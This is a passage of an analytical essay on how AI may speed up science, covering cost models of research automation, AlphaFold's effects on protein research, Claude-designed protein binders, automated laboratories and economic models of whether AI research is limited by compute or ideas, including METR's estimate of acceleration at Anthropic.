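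The first scenario assumes that every scientist makes full use of today's AI. Anthropic's team rated how well AI can do each of 7,262 research tasks and used the survey of scientists to convert the ratings into shares of working time. By this estimate, AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%.

Researchers cost $95 an hour in the model and AI agents cost $30. An agent needs 0.2 hours to save a person one hour, so $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour. If AI takes over 52% of the hours in a field, people still do the other 48%, and the AI's share costs about 3% of the old budget (52% × 6/95). The same work then costs 51% of what it did, so the field can do about 1.95 times as much with its money. The same calculation gives 1.34 for a field where AI takes over 27% of the hours. These results are close to the highest and lowest figures that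 新智元 reports for the first scenario.

| Field | Today's AI, fully used | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | about 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Arts | 1.35 | not reported | 15–16 |

Chemistry and the arts gain little from today's AI for different reasons. Chemists spend around 40% of their research time on physical tasks, such as purifying a mixture. Arts scholars spend little time on such tasks, but much of their work is interpretation, which AI does less well and no program can check. A better AI would remove the obstacle in the arts, so the gain there rises about twelvefold from the first scenario to the last, compared with less than threefold in chemistry.

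The limit of about 16 (95 ÷ 6 is 15.8) depends only on how much AI costs compared with people, not on how many good problems a field has left. If AI cost half as much, a field without physical tasks could do about 32 times as much research.

In the middle scenario, AI must do some tasks entirely, because an eightfold gain isn't possible otherwise. If people still did a quarter of every task, a budget would stretch at most 3.4 times as far, even in computer science.

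The last scenario shows how much the elasticity matters. If 40% of a chemist's work is physical and each discovery needs a fixed amount of it, the cost falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 6/95, or 44% of the original, which is a gain of only 2.3. To get 3 or 4, chemists must be able to replace some experiments with thought. When a laboratory can also move money between tasks, the constant-elasticity formula becomes

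gain = [0.4 + 0.6 × *c*<sup>1−σ</sup>]<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>,

where *c* is the relative price of AI, 6/95. An elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of 3.3, and the reported range of 3 to 4 fits any elasticity from about 0.4 to 0.7.

Even these figures are probably too high for laboratory fields. As Radar Digital notes, the model doesn't fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on equipment, materials and other costs. Physical work, at 40% of the staff budget, is then 24% of the total, so 64% of all spending goes on things AI can't replace. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain falls from 3.3 to 1.9. Better hypotheses would raise it.

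About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expect full automation by 2030, with AI carrying out whole research projects on its own, while 16% think this will never happen. Most of the respondents already used AI, and Anthropic sells it, so neither the survey nor the model comes from a neutral party. Although Anthropic has an interest in high estimates, its model puts the maximum speedup at 3 to 4 times in fields that need laboratories.

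### Could biology go ten times faster?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times its current pace. That is well above Anthropic's own ceiling for laboratory fields. Agrawal and colleagues quote the forecast but point out that heads of AI companies benefit from optimistic predictions when they raise money.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists slow experiments among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve, along with missing data, the complexity of living systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. Because of these limits, he expected a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. In reply to models like Amdahl's, he argues that intelligence gets around these limits over time, mainly through better methods and more informative experiments.

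For example, suppose one of 100 genes causes a trait. A laboratory that switches them off one at a time will need about 50 tests on average. If it can switch off many genes at once, each test can rule out about half of the remaining genes, and seven tests are enough. But if each test gives only a yes or a no, no amount of intelligence can guarantee an answer in six, because six tests have only 64 possible sets of results, too few to tell 100 genes apart.

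Good thinking can therefore replace many experiments at first, but after a certain point it can't replace any more. A single elasticity can't capture this, so the models may understate the early gains and overstate the later ones. Fields with the lowest success rates probably have the most room for improvement. Only 8.5% of drug candidates win approval, so perfect choices would yield almost 12 times as many drugs from the same number of candidates.

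To speed up the project with 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of experiments tenfold, all the work would have to fit into ten weeks. Even if the thinking took no time, the time spent on experiments would have to fall to a quarter of what it is now. If the thinking took six weeks, only four would remain for experiments, a tenth of the current amount. In a field where most experiments fail, choosing experiments better might be enough to cut the time to a quarter. Cutting it to a tenth would almost certainly require faster experiments as well.

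Amodei also argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that researchers could often have made them much earlier. His example is CRISPR. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences behind it in 1987 but turned them into a gene-editing tool only in 2012. An AI might well have shortened those 25 years, but probably not to a few months. In 2005, biologists matched pieces of CRISPR to viral DNA and inferred that it was a defence against viruses, but this required databases of viral genomes that didn't exist in 1987. They confirmed the idea by experiment in 2007. The five years between that experiment and the gene-editing tool are the clearest case of wasted time.

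The speedup from AI is also limited when each discovery builds on the one before. Suppose 50 years of biology consist of ten such discoveries, each taking five years, including two for an experiment. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the ten discoveries would still take 20 years. Laboratories couldn't shorten this by running the experiments side by side, because each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. To finish in five years, AI would have to infer the results of most experiments without running them, or laboratories would have to run each one in about six months.

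## Can AI make experiments cheaper?

For biology to progress ten times faster, laboratories would have to learn more from each experiment or run experiments far more quickly. AI might help with both. A model can predict what an experiment would find or pick the candidates most likely to pass a test. Software can also run laboratory equipment. Most of the measured results so far come from work on proteins, where biologists had already collected decades of data.

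### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To measure that shape, biologists have to make the protein, purify it and, in the most common method, grow it into a crystal and scatter X-rays off it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per structure and the time at months to years. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives a range of $100,000 to $300,000. Failures are common. An American programme that tried to measure structures on an industrial scale added structures to the public archive for fewer than 3% of its chosen proteins, at $66,000 to $138,000 for each success.

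AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists can read cheaply from DNA. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. In a regular contest, organisers score such predictions against unpublished measurements. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, a score the organisers had long treated as equal to an experimental result.

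Predicting a typical protein's structure takes minutes to hours on one graphics processor (GPU). That costs a few dollars at most, less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of measuring the structure. Most biologists pay nothing, because Google DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein found no noticeable fall in the number of structures biologists measured after 2021, up to early 2024, which suggests that predictions have not simply replaced measurements. Leading journals also kept publishing the results. Many experimenters use a predicted structure as a first draft when they interpret their own data, which saves work at the computer but not in the lab. Hill and Stein also suggest that some experts may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, in which case part of the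 spending on measurement is waste.

Biologists in neighbouring fields gained more. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no measured structure, for which AlphaFold supplied new information, rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-known protein suggested that three sperm proteins do the job together. This prediction led to more experiments because it gave the team a hypothesis worth testing, and the results supported it. Hill told Kellogg Insight that such a team would previously have had to wait and hope for somebody else's breakthrough.

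Early drug research on these proteins did not increase, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of this work secret. One plausible reason is that a protein's structure shows where a molecule might attach, but not whether attaching there would help a patient.

Mohnen and Gans studied which protein structures biologists chose to measure, comparing proteins by the share of their amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins where that share was 100%, the number of new structures rose by 41%, and the number of additional structures of proteins that biologists had already measured rose by 64%. The number of first structures did not rise, and those that did appear were mostly of proteins closely related to known ones.

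A rise of 41% can be consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones. If a laboratory moves ten experiments from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, their measure goes up even though the laboratory runs the same number of experiments.

Other studies are harder to reconcile. According to Hill and Stein, Qian (2026) found that experimenters moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those that few other scientists need. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) concludes that the predictions widened the range of research. Papers about what proteins do could have become more varied even if measurements of structure cluster around familiar proteins, but that doesn't explain the disagreement between Qian's study and Mohnen and Gans's, which both examined the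 measurements. Economists agree that AlphaFold did not put experimenters out of work, but they disagree about how it changed what experimenters study.

AlphaFold may also have changed whom laboratories hire. Hill and Stein cite Cavalli (2024), who found that life scientists running protein-prediction laboratories hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold was released in 2018.

### Who paid for the data

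AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured since the 1970s, mostly with public money. Biologists have deposited about 130,000 different structures in the public archive, the Protein Data Bank. At $100,000 each, the collection cost some $13 billion, or $65 for each of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions. Biologists wanted those structures anyway, so it would be unfair to charge the whole sum to AlphaFold. But a company that wanted to do the same in a field without such an archive would have to pay for the measurements first. Medicine, for example, has no archive of how failed molecules would have affected patients.

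Even within biology, AI saves less where data are scarce. AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it usually predicts a single fixed shape for proteins that move as they work. Researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and elsewhere are using new experimental data to guide it towards the full set of shapes. Paul Adams, quoted by Berkeley Lab, tested the predictions against measurements and found them "not always good, even if they are predicted with high confidence". Biologists who need to know exactly where a drug molecule binds to a protein still have to measure it.

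Future models will learn from whatever biologists measure now. Mohnen and Gans found that new structures increasingly show proteins in different shapes or attached to other molecules. These data are valuable because AlphaFold2 handles such cases poorly. But fewer of the new structures come from unfamiliar protein families or show new kinds of fold. A laboratory that measures an obscure protein pays the full cost, while everyone who uses the next model benefits. That is a good reason for public funders to pay for such measurements, even though predictions are free.

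### Designing proteins that stick

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers often start by looking for a molecule that binds to a chosen target protein. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two of Anthropic's models designed small proteins to bind such targets. For each target, Claude read the literature, chose where on the protein the designs should bind, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 designs, ranked from most to least promising. Two outside laboratories made and tested every design without knowing its rank or which model had produced it.

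At least one design bound its target in 14 of the 15 cases with clear test results, though two of those successes were marginal. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of designs worked, depending on the model and on whether it handled many targets at once or one at a time. Success depended much more on the target than on the model. For example, 72 of 90 designs bound to one immune-cell receptor, but none of 90 bound to a smooth bacterial protein.

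Claude was also fairly good at predicting which designs would work. Of the designs it ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same rankings. A laboratory that could afford only five tests per target would have had a hit rate of 44% if it had followed Claude's rankings.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10% to 15% as the typical hit rate in protein design, which the company calculated from a public database. On a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. These comparisons somewhat overstate Claude's advantage, because the competitions were open to amateurs and some of Claude's tools may have been newer. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* also reports high hit rates, up to 63.5% in a campaign against 133 targets.

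The biologist Claus Wilke doubted that Claude had contributed much. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026), he asked how Claude could beat human designers when it had used the same programs as everybody else, along with 16,000 words of instructions written by an expert. Two days later, in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026), he passed on an answer from Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer. Frenz said the instructions told Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2, a program only a few months old that scores binders better than its rivals.

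Anthropic's own figures support this explanation. On a collection of 3,532 older designs with known results, the fast version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62 for ranking binders above failures, where 1 is perfect, and AlphaFold3 scored 0.55. A combination of three programs scored 0.66. Much of the improvement in hit rate therefore probably came from a cheap test that better predicts the result of the expensive one, as one would expect from Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery. Claude's contribution was to do work that would otherwise take a specialist days or weeks, which matters most to laboratories that don't have one.

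### What a working binder costs

When Claude worked on one target at a time, Anthropic gave it up to $10,000 per target to run the design programs, or $333 for each of the 30 designs. Anthropic set no limit on the separate cost of running Claude.

The price of the laboratory tests is less certain. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, guesses that they cost $100,000 or more, which would be at least $76 per design if it covers all 1,320. Tests of other kinds cost far more. The cost of one working binder is the price of designing and testing one candidate, divided by the hit rate:

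| Price of one test | 10% of designs work | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,300 | $1,700 | $1,200 | $870 |
| $1,000 | $13,300 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $2,700 |
| $10,000 | $103,000 | $41,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |

Every figure in the table includes $333 of computing per design, but a designer may not need to spend that much. According to Wilke, Frenz estimates that a person using the tools directly could get similar binders for less than $200, while Claude might spend $20,000. Frenz is building a platform that would compete with Claude for such work, so this estimate is no more neutral than Anthropic's.

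Suppose, less generously, that the person spends $200 on computing for 30 designs and only 10% of them work. At $100 a test, each binder costs about $1,070, slightly less than the $1,200 for Claude with a 35% hit rate. At $1,000 a test, the person's binders cost about $10,000 each and Claude's cost $3,800. The two methods cost the same per binder when a test costs about $124. An expensive computer search is worth the money when tests are expensive, but when they cost only about $100, it may be better to order more of them.

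This leaves out the person's time. At $95 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's model of research costs, a week of work adds $3,800, or about $1,270 for each of the three binders. With that included, Claude is cheaper even at $100 a test, unless its running costs are high.

The hit rate rose and the cost of computing fell within weeks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of a newer model's designs bound, across 12 targets, though these targets may have been easier than the earlier 15. The same model made seven biology programs up to 2.5 times as fast. Later in September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported an average speed-up of about four times for more than 30 programs, and acknowledged that most protein designers could not have afforded $10,000 per target.

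If a fourfold speed-up cuts computing costs to $2,500 per target, the cost of finding a binder at a 35% hit rate falls from $1,200 to about $520 when each test costs $100, but only from $29,500 to $28,800 when each test costs $10,000. Cheaper computing therefore barely reduces the cost per binder in a field with expensive tests, whereas raising the hit rate from 35% to 50% cuts it by about 30% at any test price.

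The tests also still take weeks, as Anthropic acknowledges, which limits how much time faster design can save. A protein that binds in a dish needs much more work before it can become a drug.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In an automated laboratory, software picks a batch of experiments, robots mix the ingredients and measure what happens, and the software uses the results to pick the next batch. Each batch should be better than the last because the software stops picking mixtures that have done badly.

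In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, which is done by adding DNA to a mixture of cell extract, salts and energy-rich chemicals. GPT-5 planned what went into each 384-well plastic plate, which usually had room for 78 recipes in four copies plus controls. A program rejected any plan the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent.

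After six rounds and 29,527 recipes, the cost of ingredients had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, from $698 in the best earlier work. That is a saving of 40%, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. (OpenAI's own announcement counts more than 36,000 recipes.)

It isn't clear how much of this was due to GPT-5. Before the fourth round, which brought a large improvement, people at Ginkgo improved the DNA and the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more data from each experiment and the paper that described the earlier record. Nobody ran the same number of recipes with ordinary optimisation software for comparison. The record price also comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, because the reaction works much less well in the robots' plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the result covers one protein and one production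 system, and that experienced people had to handle reagents and improve the procedure.

The 40% figure also leaves out the cost of finding the recipe. If six months of robots, staff and computing cost $1 million, users would have to make about 3.6 kilograms of protein to recover that at a saving of $276 a gram. That is a lot of protein for a research laboratory, but not for industry.

In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University reported an automated system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing stream. Earlier systems measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second. It produced at least ten times as much data in the same time and used less material per result.

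Automation can also repeat a mistake many times before anybody notices. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made about 40 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had misread many of the measurements. In a closed loop, such an error also skews the choice of the next experiment, so someone has to check the readings independently.

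### The price of robots

A simple robot for dispensing liquids costs around $10,000, while Carnegie Mellon University planned to spend $40 million on a laboratory that scientists can operate over the internet. The cost of each test in such a laboratory depends on how many it runs. Spread over ten years, $40 million comes to $40 a test at 100,000 tests a year and $800 at 5,000, before staff and materials. This favours sharing a laboratory over building one for every department.

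Governments have begun to pay for automated laboratories. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, and in 2023 Canada gave the University of Toronto about 200 million Canadian dollars for automated laboratories that search for new materials and molecules. The American sum would pay for two or three laboratories like Carnegie Mellon's, so for now it is a trial and can't replace much ordinary laboratory work.

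Part of the expense of experiments is getting machines from different makers to work together. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other devices, developed at first with the Janelia research campus in Virginia. The company says the standard cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's machines from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies had access at the time, so there was little outside evidence for the claim. Laboratories also pay this cost mainly when they set up or change their equipment. A founder of Ginkgo told SynBioBeta that the largest costs in the daily running of automated laboratories are chemicals and disposable supplies, which a robot uses up just as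 a person does.

### What robots can't hurry

Robots can work all 168 hours of the week, so they can do about four times as much handling as a person who works 40. They can't make cells divide or mice age any faster. Growing a thousand cells into a million takes ten doublings, which is less than four hours for gut bacteria that divide every 20 minutes and ten days for human cells that divide once a day. A mouse takes about two years to grow old.

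In Ginkgo's laboratory, however, biology accounted for only five days of the six-month project, with six rounds of 20 hours each. Plates had to wait for the machines, and people spent time buying new ingredients, fixing solutions that clogged or separated, and preparing better cell extract. Practice could reduce much of that time, and a laboratory that completed a round every week would have finished in six weeks.

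Scientists can sometimes avoid a slow step by choosing a different test. Making protein without living cells, for example, avoids the wait for cells to grow. But a fast test in a plastic well may poorly predict what happens in an animal or a factory. Ginkgo's team found that recipes behaved differently even between plates and tubes. An automated laboratory could repeat the drug industry's mistake of running more and more tests that poorly predict the result that matters.

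### Getting more from the same instrument

AI can also improve instruments, which matters most when they cost too much to replace. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, for example, have to hold their mirrors almost perfectly still, and the system that steadies them adds some noise. In 2025 Google DeepMind and LIGO physicists reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had cut this noise at least thirtyfold at low frequencies in a test on the Louisiana detector. The detector as a whole improved much less because other sources of noise remain, but the software cost a tiny fraction of the price of a new detector.

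In a smaller case, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two common chemical instruments and got finished results in 23 and 19 minutes. Claude found the sample to be 96.4% pure, and the laboratory that ran the instruments had found 96.33%. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because the sample waited in a queue. A chemist there does about two minutes of hands-on work on such a spectrum, so Claude would save this laboratory more waiting than money. A single routine sample doesn't show how often Claude would make mistakes.

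Software can also propose new instruments. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used a program to search through possible arrangements of lasers and mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. It found 50 designs that outperform the best human plans in simulations, though physicists don't yet fully understand some of the layouts. The best could detect certain signals from up to about 3.7 times as far away, and so survey up to 50 times as much of the universe. The search needed only computer time, but nobody has built any of the detectors, and a government would have to pay for one to find out whether it works.

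## Is AI research limited by ideas or by computing power?

AI researchers can score a new model automatically, much as a computer checks a mathematical proof. But as in biology, experiments can be expensive. Every test uses computing power, or compute, and can cost more than the pay of the people running it. Because compute is the main instrument of AI research, the field is a good place to study whether instruments or ideas hold research back.

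The answer matters for other sciences. If AI companies mainly lack good hypotheses, an AI that supplies them will speed up its own improvement, and biologists and chemists will soon have far better tools. If the companies mainly lack compute, the supply of chips and money will limit that improvement.

### What an experiment costs

To test whether a model learns faster when it sees its training texts in a different order, a researcher can train two models that differ only in that order and compare their scores. Such tests can be cheap. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. At $2 an hour per processor, that would cost about $1,300, not counting the team's failed attempts.

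But results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Companies usually train a series of small models, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to larger models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would model text. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one test, earlier models had got worse at judging a bet by its odds rather than its outcome as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

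Small experiments are useful, but they can also understate how much an idea would help at large scale. By one estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of those years on small models, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers traced most of the gain they could eventually explain to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute.

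Experiments take up much of the compute budget. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of the models it released. But the news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research that year. Both could be right if "training" includes large runs for models that never came out, but it's unclear how many of those runs were experiments.

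### When would AI research feed on itself?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI could do everything a human researcher does while the number of chips stayed the same. They describe progress with the equation

yearly increase in *A* = θ *A*<sup>φ</sup> *F*(*K*, *L*)<sup>λ</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of a company's algorithms, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is human and AI research labour. *F* combines labour and compute with a constant elasticity of substitution, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* grows with *A*, and the extra researchers improve *A* further.

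Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If research effort stays the same, the yearly percentage gain then halves by the time algorithms are four times as good. Doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 60%. The table shows how the yearly percentage gain eventually changes each time algorithms become ten times as good.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Yearly percentage gain after a tenfold improvement |
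|---|---|
| Above 1 | 58% larger |
| Exactly 1, with a weight of 0.55 on labour | 23% smaller |
| Below 1 | 68% smaller |

Progress accelerates without limit only in the first row. Whitfill and Wu call this a software-only intelligence explosion. With an elasticity below one, it could happen only if φ were above 1, so that each percentage improvement made the next one easier. They find a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

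### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with compute should then buy much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu combined headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute into 27 yearly observations.

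The first version of the analysis uses compute itself as the input, and the second uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A hypothetical company shows why the choice of input matters so much.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, at $1 million each | 100 | 500 |
| Research compute | 100 units | 100,000 units |
| Price of a unit | $100,000 | $10,000 |
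| Compute for one full-scale run | 300 units | 300,000 units |
| Price of one full-scale run | $30 million | $3 billion |

Compute became ten times cheaper, and compute per researcher rose 200-fold. At an elasticity of one it would have risen only tenfold, so the implied elasticity is 2.3, and compute seems to replace researchers easily. But a full-scale experiment became 100 times more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. The company could afford a third of a full-scale run in both years, but its number of researchers grew fivefold, so experiments per researcher fell fivefold. That fall is small compared with the rise in price and implies an elasticity of 0.35. By this measure, researchers seem unable to replace experiments easily.

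The elasticity estimated from the real data was 2.58 for compute and −0.10 for full-scale experiments. An elasticity can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An intelligence explosion is possible under the first estimate, while under the second, AI companies would run out of experiments almost immediately.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. The first has better data, but adding the size of the largest AI models completely changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if it were the right model. The second has a serious flaw. Nobody outside the companies knows what they spent on research compute each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. Because they also used training compute to explain the result, only the number of employees was left to explain. In effect, the second analysis tests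 whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when compute was cheap. They didn't, but young, fast-growing companies may hire for many reasons, and the headcounts include salespeople and managers.

More recent models assume an elasticity instead of estimating one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the elasticity between research tasks is below one and leaves the role of experiments to later work. Most of the calculations about Anthropic below use an elasticity of one, halfway between the two camps, mainly because it simplifies the mathematics.

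### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that, on tasks with clear answers, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before.

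The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by the end of the period, though other factors probably mattered more at the start.

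Outsiders can't check this figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions, took no payment and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But readers still have to trust its judgment about how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from other inputs, which is the question that matters most here.

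Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's figure to estimate how much AI is helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. If each had previously contributed half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress (from 50 + 50 to 150 + 50).

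Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, progress rises with the square root of labour when compute stays the same, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to triple progress, or perhaps ten times, because faster researchers also use up the easy improvements faster. Cotra means that everything a researcher does, from reading to meetings, would speed up by that much, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff.

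Anthropic's employees report a speedup of about 12 times, but such self-reports have been badly wrong before. Programmers in a METR study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered even a fourfold speedup from an earlier model very unlikely. Output has also risen, but the figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

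### Who paid for the extra experiments?

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI did not lead Anthropic to run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, each additional chip becomes more useful to them, so a sensible company would buy more. With three times the labour and three times the compute, algorithms improve three times as fast without a ninefold speedup of the researchers.

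Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

The split depends partly on how contributions are counted, since Anthropic would have had little reason to buy the extra compute if AI had not made its researchers faster. It is more useful to estimate how fast progress would have been without that compute. In Greenblatt's formula, three times the labour with the same compute makes algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic would have lost a large part of its speedup in a chip shortage, even with the same AI.

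Comments from Anthropic's staff fit this. One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", naming ideas first. The quotation appears in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, so it is weaker evidence than a quotation taken directly from METR's text. If code used to hold these researchers back, AI has removed one constraint and exposed two others, much as the diagnostic method from development economics would lead us to expect.

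A weakness in Tadepalli's argument, which Barlark also mentions, is that it assumes Anthropic can get more compute without paying a higher price. In practice the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If this is expensive, Anthropic will have added less compute, and AI deserves more of the credit. In September Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI companies report how they divide their compute. Regular figures on experiments would do much to settle the dispute and give economists better data than a constant one third.

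METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company that can keep adding compute may well see no bottleneck for a year, but we would learn little from that about what happens when it can't add more.

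### Can better algorithms make up for scarce compute?

Some people think compute will never be much of a limit, because better algorithms reduce how much of it each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can train twice as many. AI already finds such improvements. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that writes and improves programs, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

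Whitfill and Wu reply that more efficient algorithms help only if a company is content to keep experimenting at the old scale. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute for research and needs 300 for a full-scale run. An algorithm that doubles the value of each unit makes the research compute equivalent to 200 of the old units. But the company will use the same algorithm to build a better flagship model, so a full-scale run is now equivalent to 600 old units, and the research compute still covers only a third of it.

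Better predictions from small experiments are more promising. If researchers can trust a test at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale run. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio of test size to full size as fixed, and a fixed ratio doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. But if AI learned to predict reliably from tests at a ten-thousandth of full scale, the same chips could run ten times as many. Such tests would help AI researchers in the way that a drug test that predicts well helps drug developers, and Gundlach's results suggest there is a lot of room for improvement. AI could also choose experiments better, or stop the hopeless ones early.

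### Two forecasts

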